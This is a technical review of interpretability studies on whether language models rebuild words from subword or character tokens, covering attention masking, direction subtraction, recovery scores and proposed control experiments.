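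All three studies suggest that pieces exchange information in the early layers, but none of them shows that this exchange builds a representation of the word. An attention weight measures what share of a value enters the mix, but not what the value contains or whether anything later depends on it. Tarasov and colleagues found that blocking attention in the layers where it was strongest made little difference, so the weights can be misleading. In the comparison with single-token words, the extra attention may reflect predictability rather than word-building, because the first half of a word predicts the second half much better than one word usually predicts the next. Blocking attention between the pieces only in layers 1 and 2, and then repeating the Patchscopes test, would show whether the early attention matters (author's proposal).

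Lad and colleagues intervened on early layers by deleting whole layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept most of their accuracy when the changes were outside the first and last layers. Deleting the first layer made performance collapse, which they take as a sign of detokenization. However, deleting a layer removes both attention and the MLP for every token, including complete words. In Pythia models, these two sublayers also run in parallel, so the first MLP uses only the current token and can't combine it with others. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about joining word pieces in particular.

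### What the MLP adds

Kaplan and colleagues have causal evidence that the MLP helps make the full word decodable at its last piece. They used the input embeddings to decode the MLP's updates there and found that the updates often matched the full word a few layers before the hidden state did. Their introduction reports this for 85% of the words, but the results section gives 70%, for words broken up by typos. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the updates that matched the full word, in only about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could decode from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

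This result is less surprising than it looks, because they chose the updates for their resemblance to the embedding of "eating" and then measured how closely the remaining state resembled that same embedding. Subtracting a vector that points towards "eating" should make the state look less like "eating", even if the model never used the vector (author's inference).

Their test with capital cities is stronger because the model has to use the country's name to complete "The capital of France is", and the answer isn't the word whose updates they deleted. Splitting the names lowered accuracy only from 95% to 88%. Deleting the updates that matched the country then lowered it far more than deleting random ones. This supports the strongest claim, that later computation uses the word's representation. But the model still answered 41% of the questions correctly after the matching updates were deleted,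 either because the deletion left part of the representation in place or because later positions could work from the two pieces separately (author's inference). Kaplan and colleagues interpret the updates as words that the MLP retrieves from memory, whereas Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes them.

### Replacing the pieces with one state

If the last token's state represents the whole word, the model should be able to work with that state alone. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding multi-token words to Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. For each word, they took the last token's state from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could decode the word. One linear map, fitted on the existing vocabulary, turned that state into an input embedding, and another turned it into an output embedding. They then trained two matrices, shared by all the new words, to refine these embeddings, and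 kept the rest of the model frozen. "Unhappiness" could then enter the model as one token, leaving no separate pieces for later positions to attend to.

As a baseline, they gave each new word the average of its pieces' embeddings and trained the same two matrices. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly.

| Text | Original model | Average of the pieces | State from the last piece |
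|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The model did almost as well with the new tokens as with the original pieces, but clearly worse with the average of the pieces. Since both versions had the same training, the difference must come from what the state adds to the separate embeddings. The loss was somewhat larger on the new words themselves than overall. On English Wikipedia, the expanded model predicted them correctly 28.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the original. The experiment also left out every word that Patchscopes couldn't decode, which in Arabic was 3,700 of the 4,400 words tried.

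Mehta and colleagues later used the same procedure in 14 languages, with more mixed results. Starting from the last token's state worked better than averaging the pieces for most languages with non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 points. Starting from the last token's state did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support. For languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging the pieces worked best.

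That seems to contradict the English results in the table, but the two studies trained and tested the new tokens differently. Mehta and colleagues set starting values for the embeddings and then trained the embeddings, so training could make up for a poor start. They also scored the models on topic classification and reading comprehension, which may require only a rough representation of some words. Kaplan's version allows less retraining and scores every token, so it is probably the better test of what the state contains (author's judgement).

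Vocabulary expansion shows that a model can use one vector in place of a word's pieces. It doesn't show that the model relies on that vector in ordinary text, where later positions can still attend to "un" and "h" directly. Geva and colleagues addressed the same question for names by letting later positions attend only to the name's last token. The equivalent test for a split word would block positions after the word from attending to "un" and "h", but keep attention within the word (author's proposal). If the model still performed normally, the state at "appiness" would be enough in ordinary text too.

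## Masking attention between the characters of a word

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether attention between the pieces of a word builds a representation of that word. They wanted to explain why language models can understand text split into single characters. They gave models questions in this form, so that "natural" became seven tokens, and blocked attention among the characters that normally make up a single token.

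### How well models read single characters

Zheng and colleagues had found that instruction-tuned models handle character input surprisingly well. Besides the Qwen and OLMo models, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept on average 79.4% of its normal performance across the 20 benchmarks. All three models kept more of their performance when they could write a free answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng's team suggests this is because a model writes its answer in canonical tokens, so it soon has some normal text in its context.

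Models' ability to join characters into words they know isn't a sufficient explanation. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words given in unusual splits, it got 90.8% right before instruction tuning and 92.0% after. The untuned model therefore recognised words almost as well, but it still wrote garbled answers.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on instructions and gave it prompts split into characters. About 79% of the words in its answers were common English words. When they trained and tested it without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's question from the model's answer, the figure was 7%. The template should make little difference to how a model joins letters, so performance on character input can change greatly for reasons unrelated to word-building (author's inference).

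Models can also use the characters as characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.5% at counting letters when the input came in characters, compared with 66.5% normally.

This robustness also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models in 27 languages on six tasks. Character input lowered the average score by 41.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20.9% for Gemma-3-12B and 16.1% for Qwen3-8B, relative to normal input. Models tended to be less robust in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces, and English was among the most stable. The study doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the vocabulary, the training data or something else. Yang and colleagues used only English question sets, so their results may not hold for languages in which models are less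 robust.

Character input also makes a prompt several times longer, which could itself do harm. To control for length, Ghosh and Jyothi tried unusual splits that were at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy on translated science questions still fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages, but in English it fell only from 88.0% to 87.9% (averaged by the author). However, a split of nearly the same length may leave most of the canonical tokens intact, so the test doesn't show how much of the harm from character input in English comes from length.

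### The recovery score

To measure word-building, Yang and colleagues defined a recovery score, the share of canonical tokens that they could decode from hidden states when the model received characters. At each layer, they compared the state at every character with the model's input embeddings and kept the five best-matching tokens. They then pooled these tokens over the whole text. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of different canonical tokens in the text and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the pool at layer $\ell$, the score is

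$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

For example, suppose the canonical tokens of "What is natural gas?" are its four words and the question mark. If the pool at layer 8 contains all of them except "natural", the score at that layer is 80% (author's example).

This score is lenient. It gives each character five guesses, although the team found that varying the number from 1 to 20 changed the level of the scores much more than their pattern across layers. It also counts canonical tokens that are single characters, such as the question mark, which the model receives intact.

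A bigger problem is that a token counts wherever it appears. In late layers, states increasingly resemble the token that the model predicts next. If a model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, the state just before "natural" could match "natural" because the model is predicting the word, not because it has processed it (author's inference).

Yang and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter score, which counts a token only if it appears among the guesses at its own characters. If $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}_{\text{group}}(t)$ is the pool from the characters of token $t$ alone, then

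$$R^{(\ell)}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,t \in \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}_{\text{group}}(t)\,\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The stricter scores were slightly lower, but the differences between models and layers stayed the same. Most of the recovered tokens are therefore decodable at the right place in the text.

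Even the stricter score accepts decoding at any character of the token, although only the last character's representation can draw on all the others. If "natural" is decodable at its "r", the model has processed only "natur", which fits "nature" equally well, so it may have predicted the rest. Counting only the last character would exclude such predictions (author's proposal).

### Recovery and accuracy

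The experiments used three instruction-tuned models and four question sets. The two ARC sets contain school science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and OpenbookQA combines elementary science with common sense. In the table, the first number in each cell is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model received characters instead of canonical tokens. The second is the highest recovery score at any layer.

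| Question set | Gemma-2-9B-It | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | −3.5 / 96.8% | −2.3 / 53.8% | −35.8 / 69.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | −4.0 / 96.6% | −4.0 / 55.4% | −33.8 / 71.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | −5.9 / 96.4% | −9.1 / 51.1% | −33.4 / 55.9% |
| OpenbookQA | −7.8 / 95.7% | −8.2 / 51.6% | −30.8 / 58.6% |

The accuracy figures for Qwen look reliable because Zheng and colleagues tested the same model on the same four sets and found losses within 1.4 points of these.

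Models that recover more canonical tokens don't consistently lose less accuracy, as they should if rebuilding those tokens were the main reason models cope with characters. Averaged over the four sets, Qwen recovers 53% of the tokens and loses 5.9 points, Llama recovers 64% and loses 33.5, and Gemma recovers 96% and loses 5.3 (author's calculations).

The highest score at any layer may be the wrong number to compare, because it ignores how early tokens become decodable. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers and keeps them decodable. Llama recovers only about a quarter early on, and the rest become decodable abruptly in the middle to late layers. If a word has to be available early to be useful, this delay would help explain Llama's poor accuracy.

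Yang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in two smaller Qwen2.5 models, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Within a family, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. But the comparison included only two or three models per family, and the larger ones did better on both measures. Size could have improved both recovery and robustness without one causing the other (author's inference).

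Even the full curve over layers doesn't explain the differences in robustness between families, since some models with similar curves differed substantially. The team found that two design differences didn't explain the gaps either: whether a model shares one matrix between its input and output embeddings, and whether it uses sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a position can attend.

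These results don't refute word-building. A model may need to rebuild words and still fail for other reasons, as the untuned models did when they recognised words but wrote nonsense. Qwen is harder to explain, because it loses about as little accuracy as Gemma but has roughly half the recovery score. Perhaps half the tokens are enough to answer most of the questions. Or perhaps Qwen represents many words in a form that doesn't resemble their input embeddings, so the score doesn't count them (author's inference). In either case, the recovery score isn't a good measure of how much a model depends on rebuilt words.

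### The two masking experiments

Yang and colleagues call attention among the characters of one canonical token in-group attention. To block it, they changed the attention scores before the softmax. If a token occupies positions $s$ to $e-1$, the mask in each chosen layer $\ell$ and head $h$ is

$$A^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for all } j,k \in [s,e)$$

The mask blocked attention between the characters of every canonical token in the text. It did not block attention between different tokens, but the softmax gives the remaining connections more weight when others are blocked.

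In the first experiment, they masked attention from a chosen layer through the last layer and measured accuracy. Masks that began in the early layers lowered accuracy substantially on all four question sets, and masks that began later had a much smaller effect. In the second, they masked attention in only the first five layers and measured the recovery score at every layer. The score fell in all three models and on all four question sets. They plotted both results without listing the values, so the direction and timing of the effects are clearer than their size.

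The first experiment suggests that the characters of a token exchange most of the information the task needs in the early layers. However, a mask that starts at layer 1 blocks everything that a mask starting at layer 10 blocks, plus attention in nine more layers, so we would expect it to do more harm even if masking only caused general disruption. The concentration of the harm in the early layers is more informative, because if masking each layer did equal damage, the harm would fall steadily as the mask started later. But Lad and colleagues found that removing a model's first layer does much more damage than removing most other layers, so the early layers may be sensitive to any disruption.

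In the second experiment, the characters could still exchange information after layer 5. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and the other two models have 28, so at least 23 layers were unmasked (author's calculation). Recovery still fell, so the later layers didn't fully compensate for the early masking. We would expect this if early attention builds words. It could also happen if later layers can join characters but work poorly on unfamiliar inputs from the early layers (author's inference).

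Accuracy fell in one experiment under masks that continue to the last layer, while recovery fell in the other under a mask on five layers. The proposed explanation is that masking prevents the model from rebuilding words, and that it gets questions wrong because it lacks those words. Researchers could test this by measuring both accuracy and recovery on each question under the same mask. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer correctly more often when the important words in a question remain decodable (author's proposal).

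### What the mask closes and what it leaves open

A mask in every layer isolates the characters of a canonical token from one another, just as it would isolate the pieces of a word. If $c_j$ is the character at position $j$, then for every position in the token and every layer,

$$h^{(\ell)}_j = f_{\ell,j}\bigl(c_1, \dots, c_{s-1},\; c_j\bigr), \qquad s \le j < e$$

In other words, the state depends only on its own character, its position and the text before the token (author's derivation).

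The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, the state at $j$ contains only $c_j$. Suppose the claim holds after some layer. In the next layer, position $j$ can attend only to itself and the positions before $s$. Those earlier positions contain nothing from the token, because attention is causal. The MLP uses only the vector at $j$, so the claim still holds after this layer.

The characters in a canonical token are contiguous, so there is no unblocked position between them that could attend to the earlier characters and pass information to the later ones.

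However, later positions can still read every character. In "What is natural gas?", the "g" of "gas" can read all seven letters of "natural" in every layer. Each letter's state can also reflect its distance from the earlier text, so the order of the letters is still available. The model could therefore combine the letters at the "g". If a word consists of several canonical tokens, this can also happen inside the word. For example, "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", so the position of "h" can read both "u" and "n".

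The mask therefore moves the first place where the model can combine the letters of "natural" from the "l" to the next character. A fall in accuracy means the model doesn't fully make up for this by combining them later. That fits the word-building hypothesis, because the model may have learned to assemble words at their last piece and may have no good way to collect seven separate letters once it reaches the next word.

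But the mask would also prevent fragments such as "nat" or "ural" from forming, and it leaves seven unusual states in the sequence, which could disrupt any later position that attends to them. So the fall in accuracy alone supports only the weakest of the three claims, that the characters exchange useful information, and only if general disruption is ruled out. The team tested for such disruption with a single question about France.

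The fall in recovery adds evidence about the token's identity. The main score covers the whole text, so "natural" would still have counted as recovered if the model had assembled it at the "g" in a form close to its embedding. The tokens that disappeared had therefore not moved to a later position in the same form. Using both recovery scores under the mask would make this clearer. If the stricter score fell and the main one didn't, the model would be assembling the word somewhere else (author's proposal).

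If accuracy stayed above guessing with a mask in every layer, the model could answer some questions without exchanging information among the characters of a token, either by combining them at later positions or by using cues such as the wording of the answer options (author's inference).

### Canonical tokens are not always words

The mask follows the tokenizer's units, so it covers a whole word only when that word is a single canonical token, as many common English words are. Likewise, the recovery score can show that the model rebuilt "appiness" but not "unhappiness", because the vocabulary has no token for the whole word.

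This matters much more in some other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3's tokenizer splits Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and several other languages almost into single characters. An average Gujarati sentence in their sample has only about 13 possible splits under this tokenizer, versus roughly $10^{60}$ under Gemma's (converted from logarithms by the author). Qwen3-8B still correctly answers 54.3% of the ARC questions translated into Gujarati.

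In such a language, most canonical tokens would contain only one character, so the mask would have almost no edges to block. It would probably do little harm, even if Qwen3 builds every Gujarati word from its letters. A mask that follows word boundaries instead of token boundaries would avoid this problem and test the claim about words directly (author's proposal).

### Whether a character can read itself

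The formula for the mask covers every pair of positions in a token, including each position paired with itself. Taken literally, it prevents a character from attending to itself as well as to the other characters in the token. The text mentions blocking attention only to other characters, so Yang and colleagues may have let characters attend to themselves in practice. Checking this would require the code, which the paper doesn't link to.

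A token of $n$ characters has $n(n-1)/2$ edges between different characters and $n$ self-edges, and the literal formula blocks both kinds. It blocks 28 edges instead of 21 for "natural", three instead of one for "is", and one instead of none for a question mark (author's calculations). Each character would still keep its own letter in the residual stream, so the derivation above holds in both cases. But attention heads that normally read a good deal from their own position would have to read only from earlier text, which could harm the model for reasons unrelated to joining letters.

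If blocked self-edges caused much of the harm, blocking only those edges should lower accuracy by a similar amount (author's proposal). The formula would also leave the first position in a prompt with nothing to attend to, so the softmax there would be zero divided by zero. A start token or a chat template in front of the question would prevent this, so the fact that the experiment ran doesn't show which version the code used.

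### Subtracting a token's direction

Masking shows whether the exchange between characters matters, but not whether the model uses the resulting word. The study's other intervention addresses this more directly. Yang and colleagues took the output embedding $w_t$ of each canonical token, the vector that the model uses to score $t$ as its next token, and treated it as the direction that stands for $t$. At each character of the token, they then changed the hidden state as follows:

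$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - \langle h_j, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

Here $\langle h_j, w_t\rangle$ is the dot product, which measures how strongly the state $h_j$ points along $w_t$. They made this change in every layer from a chosen one through the last.

Starting the attention mask in the early layers, where canonical tokens first become decodable, lowered accuracy substantially in all three models. As the starting layer moved deeper into the network, accuracy quickly recovered and then levelled off. The paper concludes that the model needs the rebuilt words early and has finished using them by the later layers.

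The score here measures how accurately the model answers, not how well the word can be decoded, so removing the direction doesn't guarantee a lower score. If the intervention works as intended, it is better evidence than the mask for the strongest claim, that later computation uses a state carrying the word's identity.

Whether it works as intended depends on the length of $w_t$. After the change, the dot product of the new state $h'_j$ with $w_t$ is

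$$\langle h'_j, w_t\rangle = \bigl(1 - \lVert w_t\rVert^2\bigr)\,\langle h_j, w_t\rangle$$

The formula removes the component along $w_t$ completely if $w_t$ has length 1 (author's derivation). If the length is 0.5, 75% of the component remains. If the length is 2, the formula reverses the component and makes it three times as large. Dividing the subtracted term by $\lVert w_t\rVert^2$ would make the change a true projection for a vector of any length.

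Yang and colleagues call $w_t$ a direction and may have scaled it to length 1 without saying so. If they didn't, the errors would compound over the layers. With a length of 2, three layers would multiply the component along $w_t$ by −27 if the layers themselves added nothing along it (author's calculation). Starting at an early layer would then do the most harm only because it repeats the change most often.

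The subtracted directions may also differ from the ones the team used to detect the tokens, because they measured recovery with input embeddings but used output embeddings for the subtraction. In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices, these are different vectors, and removing one may leave much of the other in place.

The study doesn't report a control that removes a random direction, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from simply changing the states. Even that control might be too weak, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction would usually contain only a tiny part of the state, whereas token embeddings tend to have some directions in common. Subtracting the direction of a different word of similar frequency would be a better comparison. If removing "copper" from the characters of "natural" did as much harm as removing "natural", the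 harm wouldn't depend on which word was removed (author's proposal).

Such a control is especially important for Llama, where only about a quarter of the tokens are decodable in the early layers. Subtraction starting in those layers did great harm, while subtraction starting after most tokens had become decodable did almost none. Yang and colleagues infer that the few words decodable early matter far more than the rest. But a token can fall outside the top five guesses and still have a sizeable component along its direction. If the early subtraction also covered the three quarters of tokens that weren't yet decodable, some of the harm could come from those (author's inference). Subtracting only the tokens already decodable at each layer, and then only the others, would show which group is responsible (author's proposal).

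## Separating the loss of a word from general disruption

The falls in accuracy and recovery under the character mask could still come from general disruption. Yang and colleagues checked for this by giving a model a single question, "What is the capital of France?", split into characters. They masked attention among the six letters of "France" and did not mask the other words.

### One question about France

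The mask lowered the model's probability for "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18, followed by Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. The rest of the top ten were Toronto, "Re", Frankfurt, London, Nairobi and Helsinki. The probabilities of the national capitals in the top ten add up to 0.61, or 0.65 if "Re" is the start of "Reykjavik" (author's sums). Yang and colleagues don't name the model or say which layers they masked.

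The answers resemble those of a reader who understood the question but couldn't make out the country. If the mask had disrupted the model in general, the probability would more likely have spread over unrelated words. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the mask specifically stops the model from joining the letters of "France".

However, the mask didn't affect the rest of the question, so the request for a capital should remain intact after almost any damage to those six positions. Replacing their states with noise might produce much the same list of cities (author's inference). The example is evidence against a general breakdown, but not against local damage. We can also infer little from it about the main experiments, which masked every token at once. "France" has only 15 of the 47 edges within words in this question, not counting spaces (author's calculation).

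The 0.18 for "Paris" is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model may favour Paris whenever the prompt calls for a capital but the country is unclear. Two more runs could provide one, the first with the country's name removed and the second with "Norway" in place of "France" under the same mask (author's proposal). If all three runs gave similar answers, the mask would have removed the country's identity. If "Paris" were much more likely with "France", some information about the country would have remained. Frankfurt is a small hint that some did, since it isn't a capital but starts with the same four letters as "France" (author's inference).

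A single prompt also can't show how general an effect is. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that a knockout's effect depends on the chosen prompt and layers, and that establishing a general mechanism would take more tasks and repeated interventions.

### A mask of the same size elsewhere

A matched control would block the same number of edges, at the same distances and in the same layers, without isolating the letters of a word. The six letters of "France" have 15 edges between different letters: five at a distance of one, four at two, three at three, two at four and one at five. Any six consecutive characters have the same number of edges at each distance.

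In this question, the string "l of F" is six characters long, counting its two spaces. Masking it would block 15 edges, but only the one between "o" and "f" lies inside a word. The "l" could still attend to the rest of "capital", and the later letters of "France" could still attend to the "F". If this mask did as much harm as the one on "France", the loss of the country's name would no longer explain the fall well (author's proposal).

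A single control window isn't enough, because its effect could be unusually large or small. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) measured how far they could steer an answer by redirecting a set of 100 attention heads in models that process both images and text. They compared chosen sets with random ones from the same layers. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so the result of a comparison with just one of them could have depended on which one was used.

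They ranked each chosen set among many random ones instead. If $b$ out of $R$ controls have at least as large an effect as the chosen intervention, the rank test gives

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

The France question has 18 six-character windows before the country's name. Even if masking each of them did less harm than masking "France", $p$ would be 1/19, or 0.053 (author's calculation). This question alone therefore can't meet the usual 0.05 threshold with these windows, so the test needs many questions.

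Masking equal numbers of edges doesn't guarantee removing equal amounts of attention either. If letters attend more to their own word than to the next one, the mask on "France" removes more attention and inflates the remaining weights more. Experimenters could choose windows where the mask removes a similar total weight (author's proposal). Kadir and Sonntag used an equivalent control for heads. They matched random sets of heads on how much they attended to the image, and their findings about which heads the model needed held up.

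Word length also needs matching. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen recovered at most 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. A longer word also has more edges to block, so if masking harms long words more, the cause could be either the number of blocked edges or the difficulty of joining the letters (author's inference).

Random controls can also disrupt the model too little to be a fair comparison. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Saha Roy ranked 1,600 attention heads by their importance for the first letter of a code, then removed them in groups of 100. Removing the top group reduced the model's preference for the letter it had written by 1.60 times its original size, where anything above 1 reverses the choice. Removing a random group reduced it by only 0.09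 times. But removing the bottom group, whose heads shouldn't support the choice, reduced it by 1.57 times. Saha Roy attributes this to heads in the bottom group that have large effects on everything. An intervention can therefore do far more harm than a random control even when most of that harm comes from general disruption.

### Masking a word that the answer doesn't need

A harder control is to mask a real word that the answer doesn't depend on. Consider these two prompts (author's proposal):

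- "Anna moved from Norway to France. What is the capital of the country she moved to?"
- "Anna moved from Norway to France. What is the capital of the country she left?"

Masking "France" should ruin the answer to the first question and spare the answer to the second, and masking "Norway" should do the reverse. Both names have six letters, so the masks block the same number of edges. The question comes after the names and attention only runs backwards, so a mask on "France" produces exactly the same states at both names in the two prompts. Any difference in harm must therefore come from the difference between the questions. General disruption should harm both answers by similar amounts.

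*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its prompts contain an item and two cultural identities, only one of which goes with the item. One knockout blocks attention from the associated identity to the item, and the control blocks attention from the other identity to the item. A second control applies the first knockout to the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

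Repeating a word in the prompt allows another test, for example with "France is in Europe. What is the capital of France?" (author's proposal). If we mask only the first "France", the second is still intact, so any harm to the answer is an estimate of the disruption caused by masking those letters. If we mask only the second, its letters and all later positions can still attend to the first. If missing information was the problem, the model should still mostly answer correctly in this second case, but fail when we mask both.

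If masking the second "France" still ruined the answer, either the six isolated letters might be disrupting later positions, or the model might not be using the earlier mention. Asking "France is in Europe. What is its capital?" would help to tell these apart, because the model can answer that only by using the first sentence.

### Crossed predictions

The France question contains both a country and a relation, so we can mask either one. Masking "France" should make the model lose the country but keep the relation, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues saw. They didn't report the results of masking "capital", which should make the model lose the relation but keep the country.

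"Paris" is a poor answer to test, because a model may still output it using only the information that the question is about France. Asking about Hungary would be better, and "Hungary" has seven letters, like "capital", so each mask blocks 21 edges. The table gives the author's predictions for "What is the capital of Hungary?".

| Masked word | If the mask removes that word | If the mask causes general damage |
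|---|---|---|
| "Hungary" | Other capitals, such as Vienna or Prague | Unrelated words |
| "capital" | Other facts about Hungary, such as "forint" or "Hungarian" | Unrelated words |

To score the result, let $K$ be the total probability of answers about the right country, and $R$ the total probability of answers of the right kind, here capitals. "Budapest" counts towards both. With subscripts for the masked word, a crossed score is

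$$X = (K_{\text{relation}} - K_{\text{country}}) + (R_{\text{country}} - R_{\text{relation}})$$

If each mask removes only its own word, $X$ is close to 2. If a mask lowers $K$ and $R$ by the same amount, the two changes cancel, even when one mask does more damage than the other (author's derivation). The experiment should also include questions that put the country first, because in the current question the letters of "Hungary" can attend to the damaged letters of "capital", but not the reverse.

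*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports a test that set names against descriptions in a different kind of model. Laya is a small network that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description, by reading a score from a marker in front of each option. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name in 67% of 320 questions.

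They then blocked the markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, and this share fell to 16%. Blocking the markers from reading the descriptions in the same layers raised the share from 75% to 91% on two question types that they had kept out of the search for the important components. General disruption doesn't easily explain why the two kinds of blocking had opposite effects in the same layers.

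Their other controls address inflated attention weights. Blocking attention from the markers to the question changed the share by less than three points in any window of layers. On average, 27% of the markers' attention in the middle layers went to the question, compared with about 12% to the option's own name in the layers where the name received the most. Blocking the question therefore removed more attention than blocking the name but had a much smaller effect (author's inference).

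### Results that would count against word-level assembly

If boundary windows or masks on unneeded words did as much harm as masks on needed words, the masking results would lose most of their value as evidence for word-building. But even a perfect crossed result would rule out general disruption without showing word-building, because the mask would also remove the country if later positions used its spelling directly.

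A partial mask could test whether the model needs the whole word. Of the 15 attention edges in "France", nine connect "Fra" with "nce" and the other six lie inside the two halves. Blocking only those nine would let the model build each half but prevent it from combining all six letters at any position within the word. If the model still answered correctly with those nine edges blocked in every layer, it wouldn't need to assemble "France" at the last letter. It could still join the halves at a later position, so the result would be evidence only against assembly inside the word (author's proposal).

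Comparing known words with nonwords would show whether the mask affects something specific to known words. A prompt could state an invented fact, such as "In this story, the capital of France is Paldor", and ask for it later, while a second version would use "Frunce" throughout. If the model rebuilds familiar words, the "France" version should be easier without a mask, and masking every mention should remove most of that advantage. If the mask hurt both versions equally, it would be disrupting something both kinds of string share, such as letter order. But the model might also build a temporary unit for a new name, so equal losses would be stronger evidence against the recovery of stored words than against assembly in general (author's proposal).

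Qwen's recovery score misses most of the longer tokens, so researchers could also compare known words of equal length, some decodable without a mask and some not. Masking should harm the decodable words more. If it didn't, the recovery score would not be measuring what the mask breaks (author's proposal).

### Measuring the harm

Accuracy alone can hide a lot of general damage. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is given and the probability that it is not. The mask on "France" lowered the log-odds of "Paris" from 8.4 to −1.5. A control that lowered them by 3 would do almost a third as much damage, but "Paris" would still have a probability of 0.995 and count as correct (author's calculation).

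Relative changes can mislead in the opposite direction. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* divides the change in log-probability by the size of the original log-probability, and notes that this makes the same absolute change look larger for a more confident model. For "Paris", this would give a fall of about 746,000%, because the original log-probability was almost zero (author's calculation).

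The full next-token distribution shows what replaces the right answer. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, used it to test four heads in GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. In fragments like "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window". One measure compared the probabilities of two continuations, such as "amused" and "dusty". The other measured whether the intervention changed probabilities across the whole vocabulary in the same direction as replacing "The woman is" with "The window is".

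The two measures gave different results. Timkey and Linzen compared the effect of the four heads with that of 500 random sets of four, using 100,000 resampled simulations. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations when the researchers scored the two continuations, but in only 3.5% when they scored the full distribution. At their 5% threshold, only the full-distribution measure showed a special role for the four heads.

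The same idea would turn the France example into a number. Let $I(w)$ be the surprisal of word $w$, its negative log-probability, for a question $q$. Let $q'$ be a rewording of that question and $q'_0$ the rewording with no country in it. Then

$$\delta = \rho\bigl(I(w \mid q, \text{mask}) - I(w \mid q),\;\; I(w \mid q'_0) - I(w \mid q')\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation over the vocabulary. A value near 1 would mean that masking the country changes the predictions much as leaving it out does. The rewording matters because using $I(w \mid q)$ on both sides would create a correlation automatically. A mask that merely made the model less certain could also score above zero, so $\delta$ still has to be higher for "France" than for the control masks (author's proposal).

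Accuracy on questions that don't need the blocked information directly measures general harm. In *Deneb-Vritra*, blocking the names lowered accuracy on the original, unswapped questions only from 90.3% to 90.0%. But as Khan and colleagues point out, the name and description agree on those questions, so the model can answer from either one. This makes the check easier to pass. Unrelated questions should be hard enough that general harm would lower accuracy on them.

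*Back to the Question* reports repairs and damage separately, so damage is visible even when it doesn't show in the total score. The researchers tested two groups of questions, those that a model got wrong only when irrelevant images were present and those that it got right either way. Blocking attention from the text to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 repaired 47% of the first group and damaged 5% of the second. A different mask, which blocked attention from images to anything before them, repaired 10% and damaged 57%.

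For word masks, the main comparison should be within each question. If $h_i^{\text{word}}$ is the harm from masking the needed word in question $i$, and $h_i^{\text{control}}$ is the average harm from its matched controls, specificity is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{word}} - h_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

with an interval from resampling the questions (author's proposal). Pairing removes differences in difficulty between questions.

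Intervals matter just as much for the claim that a mask spares something. Khan and colleagues estimate that accuracy on the original questions changed by −0.3 points (95% interval −2.2 to +1.6). The interval rules out a large loss, which a report of "no significant difference" alone would not.

Researchers can test a specificity score by damaging the model on purpose. Kadir and Sonntag measure whether a model needs certain heads by comparing how much masking them hurts performance when the image shows the answer and when it doesn't. They also applied this measure to groups of heads whose masking they expected to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. These groups scored at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the heads of interest. A specificity score for word masks should likewise stay near zero when researchers add noise at random positions or remove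 a layer (author's proposal).

### Checking the mask and what it removes

A coding error in the mask could be mistaken for a finding, so the implementation needs its own tests. Khan and colleagues compared their modified version of Laya with the standard one on 48 questions. The raw scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answers were identical. Copying a layer's activations into the same run changed nothing, and the attention weights still added up to one. Saha Roy also measured random hardware variation. Six identical runs differed enough that he treated effects below about 0.14 in log-odds as indistinguishable from zero.

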